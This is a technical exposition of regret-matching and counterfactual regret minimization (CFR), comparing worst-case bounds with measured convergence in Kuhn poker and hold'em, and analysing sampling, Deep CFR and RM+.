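Theorem 3 concerns one player facing any sequence of opposing strategies, so it also holds in games with more than two players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero. The argument that low regret gives a Nash equilibrium fails in these games because the players' payoffs no longer cancel. Low regret leads instead to a coarse correlated equilibrium. As in a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws the players' strategies from a known distribution, but each player must decide whether to follow the referee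 before learning which strategy was drawn for them. In an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by committing to a fixed strategy instead.

No-regret learners produce such a distribution automatically. The referee picks one of the T rounds at random and assigns each player their strategy from that round. The most a player could gain by refusing then equals their average regret, so ε is the largest average regret of any player.

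The distribution must keep each round's strategies together. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day. A driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, a driver who stops earns 0, and both lose 10 if both go. If they take turns, each earns 0.5 per day on average. Switching to always stopping would earn a driver 0, and switching to always going would earn −4.5, so neither driver has positive regret. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. If both follow their average strategies independently, they collide a quarter of the time and each loses 2.25 per day on average. Either could avoid this loss by always stopping, so the average strategies are far from a Nash equilibrium.

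CFR can also be part of methods for finding stronger kinds of equilibrium. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) uses separate learners, such as copies of CFR, for the points at which a player might stop following the referee's advice. A similar general method for Nash equilibrium is unlikely, because finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard even in two-player games if the payoffs need not sum to zero.

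### Potential games

Potential games are an exception in which learning can lead to Nash equilibria even though the players' interests are not opposed. In these games, whenever one player alone changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same payoff. For two decades, it was not known whether regret matching converges to Nash equilibria in potential games. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in October 2025 that plain regret matching can take exponentially long, while RM+ takes only polynomially many rounds if the players update in turn. These results concern the players' current strategies, not their average strategies.

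The difference comes from negative regrets. Suppose two actions now pay 1 and 0, but their regrets from earlier rounds are −100 and 100. Regret matching keeps playing only the second action for about 100 rounds, until the first action's regret becomes positive. RM+ would have stored 0 instead of −100, so after one round the regrets are 1 and 100, and it starts to play the better action with probability 1/101.

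Anagnostides and colleagues construct a game in which such delays compound. Two players receive the same payoff, and the payoff matrix contains a path of cells with steadily rising payoffs. At each cell, one player can reach the next by changing their action. But that action did badly in all earlier stages, so its regret is very negative by the time it becomes useful. Stage k lasts at least (k − 2)/2 times as long as the stage before it. With 11 actions each, the players need at least 640 million rounds to come within 1/22 of a Nash equilibrium. The result also holds if the players take turns updating, and a modified version of the game covers players who begin with equal probabilities.

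With regret matching, the neglected action would not have earned much more over the whole history than the learner did, so average regret still falls like 1/√T and play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

RM+ avoids the delay because each update improves the player's payoff against the others' current strategies. If a best response would gain g, the update gains at least g² divided by the sum of the player's regrets. For payoffs with a range of 1 and m actions, that sum is at most m√T after T rounds. If only players who could gain more than ε update, each round with at least one such player raises the potential by at least ε²/(m√T). If the potential has a range of Φ, there can be at most (mΦ)²/ε⁴ such rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same dependence on ε when every player updates each round.

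Their argument would give a faster rate if the regrets stayed bounded, but they could not determine whether this happens. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana settled the question in August 2026 in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*. They showed that when players take turns using RM+ in a potential game, each player's total regret stays below a constant, however long they play.

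Let r and r′ be a player's regret vectors before and after an update, s the sum of the entries of r′, and G the payoff gained by the update. The proof starts from an exact identity:

2sG = ‖r′‖² − ‖r‖² + ‖r′ − r‖²

The last term is at least (‖r′‖ − ‖r‖)², so the right side is at least 2‖r′‖·(‖r′‖ − ‖r‖). Since s is at most √m·‖r′‖, it follows that

‖r′‖ − ‖r‖ ≤ √m·G

The regret vector can therefore grow by at most √m times the improvement in the player's payoff. When players update one at a time, the potential rises by as much as the updating player's payoff, so the improvements can't total more than Φ. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana reduce the factor to √(m − 1), which is the best possible. A player who starts with zero regrets then never has a total regret above √(m − 1)·Φ, so their average regret falls like 1/T.

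The number of rounds needed to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium falls from the order of 1/ε⁴ to the order of 1/ε². With ten actions, a potential function with range 1, and ε = 0.1, the earlier bound is about a million rounds and the new one about 950. The proof does not cover simultaneous updates, because two players' changes can lower the potential when made together, even if each change would raise it alone.

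## How many iterations does the bound promise, and how many are needed?

For any target accuracy, the bound gives a number of iterations by which CFR is guaranteed to reach it. In Kuhn poker that number is in the millions, but an actual run reaches the same accuracy in under a thousand. The gap is far greater in larger games.

### Kuhn poker

The plain bound on either player's average regret, Δ·N·√|A|/√T, is about 34/√T chips per hand. It falls to 0.01 after about 11.5 million iterations, which guarantees a Nash gap of at most 0.02.

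An appendix to the 2007 paper by Zinkevich and colleagues contains a much better bound for poker. It counts points in the betting instead of information sets. The first player in Kuhn poker acts at two such points, at the start and when facing a bet after checking. Each point corresponds to three information sets, one for each card. The plain bound gives each information set the full range of 4, as if its card were always dealt. But counterfactual values include the probability of the deal, which is 1/3 for each card, so the local range is at most 4/3, and the three information sets together add only as much to the bound as one with the full range.

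The same holds in any poker game in which both players see all the betting. For a fixed betting sequence, the probabilities of the cards a player might have seen add up to 1. Summing the local bounds over all those cards leaves a single term for the sequence, and

average overall regret ≤ (Δ/√T) · Σ √|A(B)|

where the sum runs over the betting sequences B after which the player has to act, and |A(B)| is the number of actions available there. In Kuhn poker this is 2·√2·4/√T, or about 11.3/√T, for each player. It reaches 0.01 after 1.3 million iterations.

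The betting-sequence bound doesn't depend on the number of cards. If the deck had 100 cards instead of three, each player would have 200 information sets and the plain bound would be 33 times as large, but the betting-sequence bound would still be 11.3/√T. Each iteration would take longer, because the program would go through 9,900 deals instead of six.

Using the exact local ranges worked out earlier for Kuhn poker lowers the bound further, as does replacing |A| with |A| − 1. The limit on the Nash gap in the table is the sum of the two players' bounds.

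| Version of the bound | Limit on the Nash gap | Iterations for a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bound | 67.9/√T | 11.5 million |
| Betting sequences | 22.6/√T | 1.3 million |
| Exact local ranges | 11.3/√T | 320,000 |
| Exact local ranges and \|A\| − 1 | 8/√T | 160,000 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes a run of ordinary CFR on this game. The program computed the Nash gap exactly by trying all 64 deterministic strategies of each player. The gap was 0.0466 after 100 iterations, 0.0244 after 500, 0.0130 after 1,000 and 0.0090 after 2,000. It fell unevenly, first dipping below 0.01 at iteration 930 but rising above it again by iteration 1,000. The run reached a gap of 0.02 in fewer than 1,000 iterations. The plain bound requires more than 11,000 times as many, and the best bound in the table requires at least 160 times as many.

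Multiplying each measured gap by √T gives values between 0.40 and 0.55, so the gap fell roughly as fast as 1/√T over these 2,000 iterations. The plain bound has the same rate, but its constant of 67.9 is far too large.

The bound also rules out nothing during the early iterations. *BluffJAX* (2026) gives the exploitability of a player who picks every action with equal probability as 0.4583 in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds. These figures are half the Nash gap. Brown and colleagues point out that some papers average the two players' possible losses and others add them, so published numbers can differ by a factor of two.

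CFR starts from this random strategy. In Kuhn poker, the plain bound guarantees an improvement only after about 5,500 iterations. In Leduc hold'em, it takes about 79 million, because the game has 468 information sets per player, up to three actions at each and a payoff range of 26 chips. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), CFR had an exploitability of 0.0957 in Leduc hold'em after 100 iterations, about 1/25 that of random play.

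### The experiments of 2007

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game was too large, so they solved simplified versions, called abstractions, that keep all the betting but group similar cards together. In the largest version, they sorted the possible pairs of private cards into ten equally large groups by strength. They split every group into ten after each new deal of shared cards, which gave 10,000 possible sequences of groups by the last betting round. This version has 1.65 × 10^12 game states and 5.73 × 10^7 information sets.

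In each iteration, the program drew one deal at random and updated only the 6,378 information sets possible with those cards, 3,189 for each player, instead of going through the whole tree. This let four processors run about 1,700 iterations per second. The largest run took just under 14 days to complete 2 billion iterations.

Zinkevich and colleagues calculated how much a perfect opponent would win from the final strategy within the simplified game. The table shows this exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. They give the number of information sets only for the largest version, and the other three numbers follow from the betting rules.

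| Groups per round | Game states | Information sets | Iterations | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 3.6 million | 100 million | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 7.5 million | 200 million | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 23.6 million | 750 million | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 57.3 million | 2 billion | 2.2 |

For the largest version, with Δ = 48 small bets and up to three actions, the plain bound is about 2.4 billion/√T small bets per hand. After 2 billion iterations, the bound is 53,000 small bets per hand, although nobody can lose more than 24 in a hand. The measured value was 0.0022, which the plain bound would guarantee only after about 10^24 iterations.

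The betting-sequence bound is much tighter because it replaces 28.7 million information sets per player with 3,189 betting sequences. After 2 billion iterations it is 5.9 small bets, which is still worse than the result of always folding. Guaranteeing 0.0022 small bets would take about 1.5 × 10^16 iterations.

These comparisons are rough, because both bounds apply to iterations that cover the whole tree. The actual program sampled the cards, which weakens the guarantee by an amount that the next section explains. But a sampled iteration takes far less work, and all 2 billion sampled iterations together visited about as many states as 22 full passes through the tree.

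The exploitability also fell faster than 1/√T. It was below 13 thousandths after 200 million iterations. Ten times as many iterations would have reduced it to about 4 thousandths at a rate of 1/√T, but they reduced it to 2.2 thousandths.

Under the plain bound, the number of iterations needed grows with the square of the number of information sets. Going from five groups to ten multiplies the information sets by 16, so it could multiply the iterations by about 250. The experiments used 20 times as many iterations for ten groups as for five, and the ten-group strategy was more accurate. When Zinkevich and colleagues plotted exploitability against iterations divided by the number of information sets, the curves for five, eight and ten groups almost coincided, so in practice the iterations needed grew about linearly with the number of information sets.

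Even this linear growth probably comes mainly from the sampling, because each iteration covers a smaller part of a finer game. A particular last-round information set gets an update only when its cards come up, which happens once in 10,000 iterations with ten groups per round and once in 625 with five. In all four runs, each such information set received roughly 150,000 to 200,000 updates. This explanation fits the betting-sequence bound, under which a finer grouping of the cards would not require more iterations if every iteration covered the whole tree.

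These numbers don't measure how much grouping the cards weakens a strategy. A strategy that is nearly unbeatable in the simplified game can have large weaknesses in real poker. Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute a strategy's exploitability in the full game at the time, so they had their programs play full Texas hold'em against each other. The ten-group program beat the five-group one by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand and the eight-group one by 6.

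### Solving the full game

Eight years later, Bowling, Burch and colleagues solved the full game in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), which presented the strategy of the program Cepheus. They merged only hands that are equivalent because the suits are interchangeable, which left 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, over 200,000 times as many as in the largest experiment of 2007.

They used CFR+, a faster variant that a later section describes, and each iteration covered the entire game. One iteration took 61 minutes on a cluster of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The computation stopped after 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days, or 900 years of work for a single core. An average opponent who knew the final strategy and played perfectly against it would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (A big blind is the same size as a small bet.)

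Bowling and colleagues set the target at one thousandth of a big blind per hand. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, without ever making a mistake against the program. Even after all those hands, an edge below the target could not be distinguished from luck at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved". The two best responses also show that the dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, an interval whose width is the Nash gap.

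The theory could not have predicted this success. Burch (2017), one of the program's creators, later derived a better bound for CFR in a doctoral thesis. Like the betting-sequence bound, it accounts for card probabilities, but it also counts only the information sets that a single plan can reach. For the player who acts first, the new bound is 4,230/√T big blinds per hand, 63 times smaller than the betting-sequence bound.

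After 1,579 iterations, the new bound is still 106 big blinds. No player's regret can exceed 48 big blinds per hand, and Burch notes that the bound falls below this trivial limit only after 7,767 iterations. Reducing the bound to one thousandth of a big blind would take about 18 trillion iterations, or 2 billion years at 61 minutes per iteration.

The theorem applies to the average of all the strategies played, but Cepheus uses the strategy from the last iteration. Bowling and colleagues chose it because they found it less exploitable than the average. No version of the regret bound covers this strategy, and they know how good it is only because they computed the best response to it.

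### Why so few iterations are enough

Games with a single decision have no information sets to add up, so they show how much of the difference comes from self-play alone. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) ran CFR on a version of matching pennies in which the row player wins 1 if both coins show heads, wins 4 if both show tails, and otherwise loses 2. The payoff range is 6, so the bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.001 only after 72 million iterations, but CFR first reached that level after 3,539.

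Tammelin and colleagues also tested CFR on ten random games with 1,000 actions per player and payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The factor √|A| makes the bound much larger here, so it guarantees 0.001 only after about 70 billion iterations. CFR reached 0.001 in an average of 510 iterations over the ten games. That is a seventh as many as it took for matching pennies, even though the bound requires about a thousand times as many for the random games.

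The bound holds even against an adversary who makes the learner's regret vector as long as possible in every round, whereas an opponent in self-play only tries to reduce its own regret. This hurts the learner in a zero-sum game, but it doesn't produce the carefully timed sequences that cause the worst case. *Lazy-CFR* (2018) proves a lower bound on regret against a true adversary, and CFR's guarantee exceeds it by at most a factor of about the square root of the game's depth. Most of the gap between the guarantee and the actual regret would therefore disappear against such an opponent.

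As play gets closer to equilibrium, the actions a player still uses earn nearly the same payoff, so the player has less to regret in each round. The proof bounds total regret by the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the per-round regret vectors, and this sum grows slowly if the vectors get shorter.

As a rough check of this explanation, Burch fitted power laws to the exploitability of CFR in three poker games and several matrix games, with the players updating in turn. The exploitability of the average strategies fell like T^(−0.80) in Kuhn poker, and the exponents across all the games ranged from −0.72 to −0.89. The exploitability of the current strategies fell much more slowly, like T^(−0.25) in Kuhn poker.

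Suppose the regret vectors shrink as fast as the exploitability of the current strategies. In Kuhn poker, their squared lengths then fall like T^(−0.5), the sum of the squares grows like T^0.5, and total regret grows at most like T^0.25. Average regret therefore falls at least as fast as T^(−0.75), close to the measured T^(−0.80). The same calculation gives an exponent of 0.68 for Leduc hold'em, where Burch measured 0.72, and 0.74 for rock-paper-scissors, where the measured exponent was 0.76. The agreement suggests that shrinking regrets explain most of the faster rate in these games, though this is not a proof, because an action with a small probability can have a large negative regret.

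The exponent matters a lot for high accuracy. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many iterations at a rate of T^(−0.5), but only 18 times as many at T^(−0.8). The run in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* was closer to T^(−0.5), but it had only 2,000 iterations, while Burch's run on the same game had up to a million. Updating the players in turn (alternation), which often speeds up CFR, may also have helped. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) tested four common explanations for the speedup and found that none of the mechanisms they propose is equivalent to alternation.

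In games with many decisions, rarely reached information sets also make the bound looser. The betting-sequence bound corrects for unlikely cards but still assumes that the opponent might always bet in the way that leads to a given decision. Real strategies avoid most of the tree. For example, when Cepheus is the dealer, it almost never makes the last raise allowed in the first betting round, and with a pair of aces it does so less than 0.01 percent of the time. The opponent's decisions after that raise then have weights close to zero, so hardly any regret can build up there. The betting-sequence bound still counts that whole branch of the tree in full, including three more rounds of betting.

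Finally, as the previous section showed, Theorem 3 overcounts because it adds up positive regrets even at decisions that no single plan could reach together. This matters little in Kuhn poker, where a player makes at most two decisions in a hand. It matters more in hold'em, where a player may act more than ten times in a hand and the unreached branches far outnumber the reached ones.

In Kuhn poker, for example, better accounting for cards, payoffs and actions reduces the number of iterations guaranteed to be enough from 11.5 million to 160,000, a factor of 72. The remaining gap, a factor of at least 160, comes mostly from assuming a worst-case opponent.

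The bound is of no use for deciding when to stop, so programs measure exploitability directly. Burch explains that computing the best responses takes about as much work as one iteration of CFR, so an occasional check adds little to the total. Such a check determined when the Cepheus computation ended. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, reduce the number of checks needed for a newer variant of regret matching. The variant's regret vector grows a little in every round, and they found that this growth closely tracks the Nash gap of the current strategies in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. A program can therefore estimate the gap from numbers it already has. Compared with checking after every iteration, this required 126 times fewer best-response computations in Kuhn poker and 64 times fewer in Leduc hold'em.

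## Does the guarantee survive sampling and function approximation?

The bound for CFR assumes that the program computes exact counterfactual values in every iteration, which takes a full pass through the game tree. One pass through limit hold'em took Cepheus about an hour, and other popular games are far larger. *Accelerating Nash Equilibrium Convergence in Monte Carlo Settings* (Ju, Hei and colleagues, 2023) gives 10^162 information sets for no-limit Texas hold'em, 10^121 for mahjong and 10^83 for the card game DouDizhu.

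Programs for such games estimate the values from a small random part of the tree. If the estimates are right on average, regret still falls like 1/√T, but with a larger constant. A table of regrets for so many information sets wouldn't fit in memory, so some programs train a neural network to predict the regrets. The network's errors may not average out, and regret can then level off above zero.

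### Three ways to sample

In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. In the first round, when both players choose every action with equal probability, the counterfactual value of calling is 1/6 higher than that of folding. To compute this difference exactly, a program has to go through all the deals and all the first player's moves.

Chance sampling draws one deal per iteration and goes through all the betting for that deal. If the second player doesn't get the queen, the estimate at this information set is zero. If the first player has the jack, calling earns 3 chips more than folding, and the first player bets half the time, so the estimate is 1.5. If the first player has the king, the estimate is −0.5. Each of these two deals has probability 1/6, so the mean is 1.5/6 − 0.5/6 = 1/6. This equals the exact value, so the estimate is unbiased.

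External sampling also draws the opponent's moves, but still tries every action of the player whose regrets it updates. Outcome sampling draws that player's actions too, so each iteration follows a single hand. It gets the payoff of only one action at each decision and divides this payoff by the probability of drawing that action. This correction, called importance weighting, keeps the estimate unbiased.

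| Method | What the program draws | Nonzero estimates of "call minus fold" | Probability of each | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance sampling | cards | 1.5, −0.5 | 1/6 | 0.62 |
| External sampling | cards, opponent's moves | 3, −1 | 1/12 | 0.90 |
| Outcome sampling | cards, all moves | 4, 2, 2, −4 | 1/24 | 1.28 |

All three estimates have a mean of 1/6. The less of the tree an iteration covers, the more the estimate varies.

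### The 2007 analysis of chance sampling

Zinkevich and colleagues used chance sampling in their poker experiments and analysed it in an appendix. They distinguish the measured regret, which the program adds up from the deals it draws, from the true regret, which it would get from full passes through the tree.

The measured regret at an information set I changes only when the sampled cards are consistent with I. If this happens C(I) times in T iterations, the regret-matching bound limits the total measured regret there to Δ√(|A|·C(I)). The bound uses the full payoff range Δ because the probability of the cards no longer scales down the payoffs.

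For any given betting sequence, each deal leads to exactly one of the player's information sets, so the counts C(I) add up to T. With at most Y card groups, their square roots add up to at most √(YT). If the player can face b different betting sequences, then

measured average regret ≤ Δ·b·√|A|·√Y / √T

This bound is √Y times the corresponding bound for full passes. In the largest game of 2007, Y was 10,000, so the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many iterations. But each sampled iteration visits 18,496 states instead of 1.65 × 10^12, a reduction by a factor of nearly Y². Sampling therefore cuts the total work by a factor of about 8,900.

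The second part of the analysis bounds the difference between estimated and true regret. If an information set's cards come up in a round, its estimated regret is its true regret divided by the probability of those cards. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. (The program's actual estimate also depends on the opponent's cards, but it has the same mean and stays within the same range, so the argument still works.) Each round's error has a mean of zero regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, so the product of errors from two different rounds also has a mean of zero. The mean square of the summed errors therefore grows like T instead of T², and the average error shrinks like 1/√T.

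A large deviation is unlikely if the mean square is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

true average regret ≤ Δ·b·√(|A|·Y) / √T + 2Δ√(N·b·|A|) / √(δT)

where N is the number of the player's information sets. For the run of 2 billion iterations and 95 percent certainty, the two terms are about 590 and 5,000 small bets per hand, again far above the measured exploitability. Greater certainty is expensive. Lowering δ from 5 percent to one in a million makes the second term 224 times larger.

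### Monte Carlo CFR

Chance sampling helps most when chance accounts for much of the tree's size, as in poker. In 2009, Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues extended the idea to other games in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. They introduced Monte Carlo CFR, a family of algorithms that includes all three kinds of sampling. Brown and colleagues state the bound for external sampling as

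average regret ≤ (1 + √(2/δ)) · Δ·N·√|A| / √T

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the plain bound for the whole game multiplied by a factor of 7.3 for 95 percent certainty, or about 1,400 if δ is one in a million.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, published in 2020, reduce this dependence on δ to a logarithm. They compare the learner with one fixed plan for the whole game. In each round, the true regret towards this plan differs from the estimated regret by an error with mean zero given all earlier draws. Such errors form a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits their sum. With probability at least 1 − δ,

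true regret ≤ estimated regret + (Δ + Δ′)·√(2T·ln(1/δ))

Here Δ′ limits how much the estimated payoffs of two strategies can differ in one round. For chance sampling and external sampling, Δ′ equals Δ. Lowering the allowed probability of failure from 5 percent to one in a million now makes the extra term only 2.1 times larger.

The step from this inequality to the Nash gap is incomplete, because the inequality holds with high probability for a plan fixed in advance, whereas the Nash gap involves the best plan in hindsight. In self-play, the opponent's strategies react to the random draws, so the draws also affect which plan turns out best. Requiring the inequality to hold for all P deterministic plans at once repairs the proof and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(P/δ). In larger games, this correction is at most of the same order as CFR's regret bound without sampling, so the rate in T doesn't change.

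In Kuhn poker, where the first player has 27 plans, the repaired extra term is about 28/√T for 95 percent certainty, compared with about 215/√T in the older bound. Each is added to the plain bound of 33.9/√T. If δ, the allowed probability of failure, is one in a million, the repaired term is 47/√T and the older one is 48,000/√T.

The martingale argument requires each estimate to have the right mean given all earlier draws, so a program can't correlate its draws arbitrarily. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) changes the rule for drawing chance events but keeps the external-sampling estimator of regret. The bound above still holds for any such rule that meets the requirement on the mean.

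### The price of seeing a single hand

Outcome sampling can learn from played hands without a perfect simulator of the game, but its estimates can be very large. Its Δ′ is Δ divided by the program's smallest probability of drawing any sequence of the player's own moves. The program can't simply draw from the current strategy, because regret matching often gives an action zero probability.

A common solution is to explore. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), the player whose regrets are being updated picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the current strategy. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also mixes in exploration at every information set. This keeps the estimates unbiased and finite, but the importance weights multiply with each action in the hand. With ε = 0.1 and three actions,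 an action the current strategy avoids is sampled with probability 1/30. Five such actions in a row have a probability of about one in 24 million, so a single payoff can be multiplied by about 24 million when it is added to the regrets.

Farina and colleagues avoid such weights with a balanced sampling strategy, which chooses each action in proportion to how many complete sequences of the player's own moves begin with it. In Kuhn poker, where the first player can act again only after checking, the balanced strategy bets with probability 1/3 and checks with probability 2/3. Each of the three sequences then has probability 1/3, so the largest weight is 3, compared with 4 when every action is equally likely. In any game, the largest weight is at most the player's total number of actions across all information sets.

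This doesn't yet give a complete guarantee, because large estimates also increase the estimated regret on the right side of the inequality. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* points out that Farina and colleagues leave that term unbounded, and gives a full bound for a variant called Balanced CFR, which uses a different balanced strategy for each of the game's H stages. With regret matching and rewards between 0 and 1 at each stage, its total regret is of order √(H³·N·|A|²·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm that learns from played hands can guarantee regret of lower order than √(N·|A|·T), so the dependence on N and T is essentially the best possible. The guarantee covers the strategies that the algorithm is training, but not the exploratory strategies it plays to collect data, which may earn much less.

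### Reducing the variance

The range of the estimates matters less if extreme values are rare. Farina and colleagues also prove a version of their bound in which the extra term depends mainly on the variances of the errors. If each round's error has standard deviation s, the extra term in average regret is of order s/√T for large T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Schmid, Burch and colleagues, 2018) lowers the variance with baselines, which are guesses of what each action is worth. The program applies the importance weight only to the difference between the sampled payoff and the guess, then adds the guess back. This doesn't change the mean, whatever the guess, and it removes much of the noise when the guess is good. For the queen facing a bet, correct guesses for both actions against each opposing card would reduce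 the standard deviation of outcome sampling from 1.28 to 0.90, the same as for external sampling.

Noise can also affect the choice of learning rule. Farina and colleagues compared regret matching with two gradient-based methods, using balanced outcome sampling and averaging 100 samples per estimate. Regret matching did clearly better in two of the four games, even though each gradient method used the best of four step sizes. They suspect that noisier estimates make the choice of step size matter more.

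### When a model estimates the regrets

A model that predicts regrets from a description of the situation doesn't need a separate entry for each information set. But the learner then plays in proportion to an estimate w_t of its positive cumulative regrets, not to the true vector v_t. The proof of the regret bound shows what changes. The next regret vector r_{t+1} is now perpendicular to w_t, so

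v_t·r_{t+1} = (v_t − w_t)·r_{t+1} ≤ Δ·e_t

where e_t is the sum of the absolute errors over all actions. The squared length of v_t can therefore grow by an extra 2Δ·e_t in each round, which gives

average regret ≤ √(Δ²(|A| − 1)·T + 2Δ·Σ e_t) / T

D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, prove bounds of this kind for a family of rules. For regret matching, their bound has a factor of 4 instead of 2 if payoffs range from 0 to Δ. The bounds hold however the model produces its estimates, so the errors can be random, systematic or adversarial.

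The result depends on how fast the errors grow. If e_t stays below a constant, the sum of the errors grows like T and average regret still falls like 1/√T. But if a model estimates the average regret per round with a fixed error ε, the error in the cumulative regret is e_t = εt, and the sum grows like εT²/2. As T increases, the bound then approaches √(Δε) instead of zero.

A small example shows that the floor can be real. In each round, one of two actions pays 1 and the other pays 0, and they swap every round. The model overestimates the average regret of the action about to pay 0 by 0.005 and underestimates the other's by the same amount. If both actions have a true average regret of c, the learner plays the wrong action with probability 1/2 + 0.005/(2c), which adds about 0.005/(2c) per round to both cumulative regrets. The average regret settles where this addition equals c, so c² = 0.0025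 and c = 0.05.

| Rounds | Average regret with exact values | Average regret with errors of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.050 |

The regret stays at 0.05, ten times the error in each estimate, however long the learner plays. The bound above levels off at 0.1 in this case, because the two errors add up to ε = 0.01. Lowering the regret to 0.005 would require errors a hundred times smaller. The errors are so harmful because of their timing. If their direction were random and unrelated to the next payoffs, their effects would mostly cancel, as those of sampling errors do.

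Hedge's bound has the error term outside the square root, but that term measures errors in the action probabilities instead of the regrets. D'Orazio and colleagues note that either rule can have the better bound, depending on how large the cumulative regrets are. In *Regret Minimization with Function Approximation in Extensive-Form Games*, D'Orazio (2020) tested both kinds of rule in Leduc hold'em and the card game goofspiel. Rules of the regret-matching type did better with small errors, while exponential rules like Hedge sometimes did better with large ones.

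### Deep CFR

Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines external sampling with neural networks. In each iteration, it makes K sampled passes through the game tree for one player and stores the sampled regrets in a memory. It then trains a new network from scratch to predict the average of the stored regrets at each information set. Regret matching can use this average instead of the total sampled regret because the two are proportional, and the strategy depends only on the regrets' proportions. After the final iteration, Deep CFR trains a second network to predict the average strategy.

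The theorem for Deep CFR gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average regret ≤ (1 + √(2/(δK))) · Δ·N·√|A| / √T + 4N√(|A|·Δ·ε)

Here ε bounds how far the network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest achievable value in any iteration. Even a perfect network has some error on the stored regrets, because they are noisy samples. More iterations reduce the first term, while more passes per iteration reduce only the part of it that comes from sampling. Neither reduces the second term, so the bound cannot fall below it.

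The published floor contains a mistake. The proof calls for the size of the network's errors, but the training loss measures their square, and one step treats the two as the same. The units reveal the problem. Converting payoffs from dollars to cents should raise any regret a hundredfold, but it raises this floor a thousandfold. Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality at that step corrects the floor to

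4N√(|A|·Δ·√ε)

Halving the floor therefore requires reducing the excess loss to a sixteenth of its value. In Kuhn poker, with N = 6, |A| = 2 and Δ = 4, a typical error of 0.01 chips gives a floor of about 6.8 chips, which is more than the maximum regret a player can have per hand. A floor of 0.01 chips would require a typical error of about 2 × 10^−8 chips.

The theorem also assumes that the memory never fills up. Once it is full, Deep CFR keeps a random selection of all samples so far, a method called reservoir sampling. Brown and colleagues found that this works well but didn't analyse it formally. They also give no bound for the version that puts more weight on later iterations, which converged moderately faster in their experiments. The theorem bounds the regret of the strategies during training but doesn't cover the error of the second network. A program can avoid that error by storing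 the network from every iteration and picking one at random for each hand.

Despite the weak guarantee, Deep CFR played well in large games. One test was flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has over a billion information sets. With a network of only 98,948 parameters, Deep CFR did better than neural fictitious self-play, the leading earlier method that used neural networks without poker-specific knowledge.

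## Do CFR+ and other faster variants have a better bound?

The CFR variants in use today are often at least ten times faster than the original, but none of the standard ones has a smaller worst-case bound, and most have a larger one. No learner can guarantee average regret below the order of 1/√T against an adversary, so a new update rule can only improve the constant.

### Resetting negative regrets

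RM+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, stores a value q(a) for each action and resets it to zero after any round that would make it negative:

q_t(a) = max(q_{t−1}(a) + r_t(a), 0)

The learner then plays each action with probability proportional to q_t(a).

Most of the earlier proof still applies. The learner plays in proportion to q, so the next regret vector is again perpendicular to q. Replacing a negative entry with zero can't make the vector longer. The length of q_T is therefore at most Δ√(|A|·T), as before.

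The proof needs one new step, because q_t(a) is no longer the cumulative regret R_t(a) or its positive part. A reset can only raise the stored value, so q_t(a) is never below R_t(a), and the length of q_T still bounds the external regret. This gives the same bound, Δ√|A|/√T. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) notes that RM+ is much faster in practice but has the same proven rate.

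In the earlier example, where three actions yield a payoff of 1 in turn, RM+ and regret matching both end with an external regret of 2/3. RM+ looks worse when measured by the squared length of the stored vector, which is 22/9 for RM+ and 12/9 for regret matching. The proof's limit on this squared length is 24/9.

RM+ has an advantage when the best action changes, as in potential games. Suppose action A has a payoff of 1 and action B has a payoff of 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. Regret matching keeps playing A for another 1,000 rounds, while RM+ plays B with certainty from the third round after the swap. Yet regret matching's external regret over all 2,000 rounds is only 0.5, because it earned 999.5 and either action alone would have earned 1,000.

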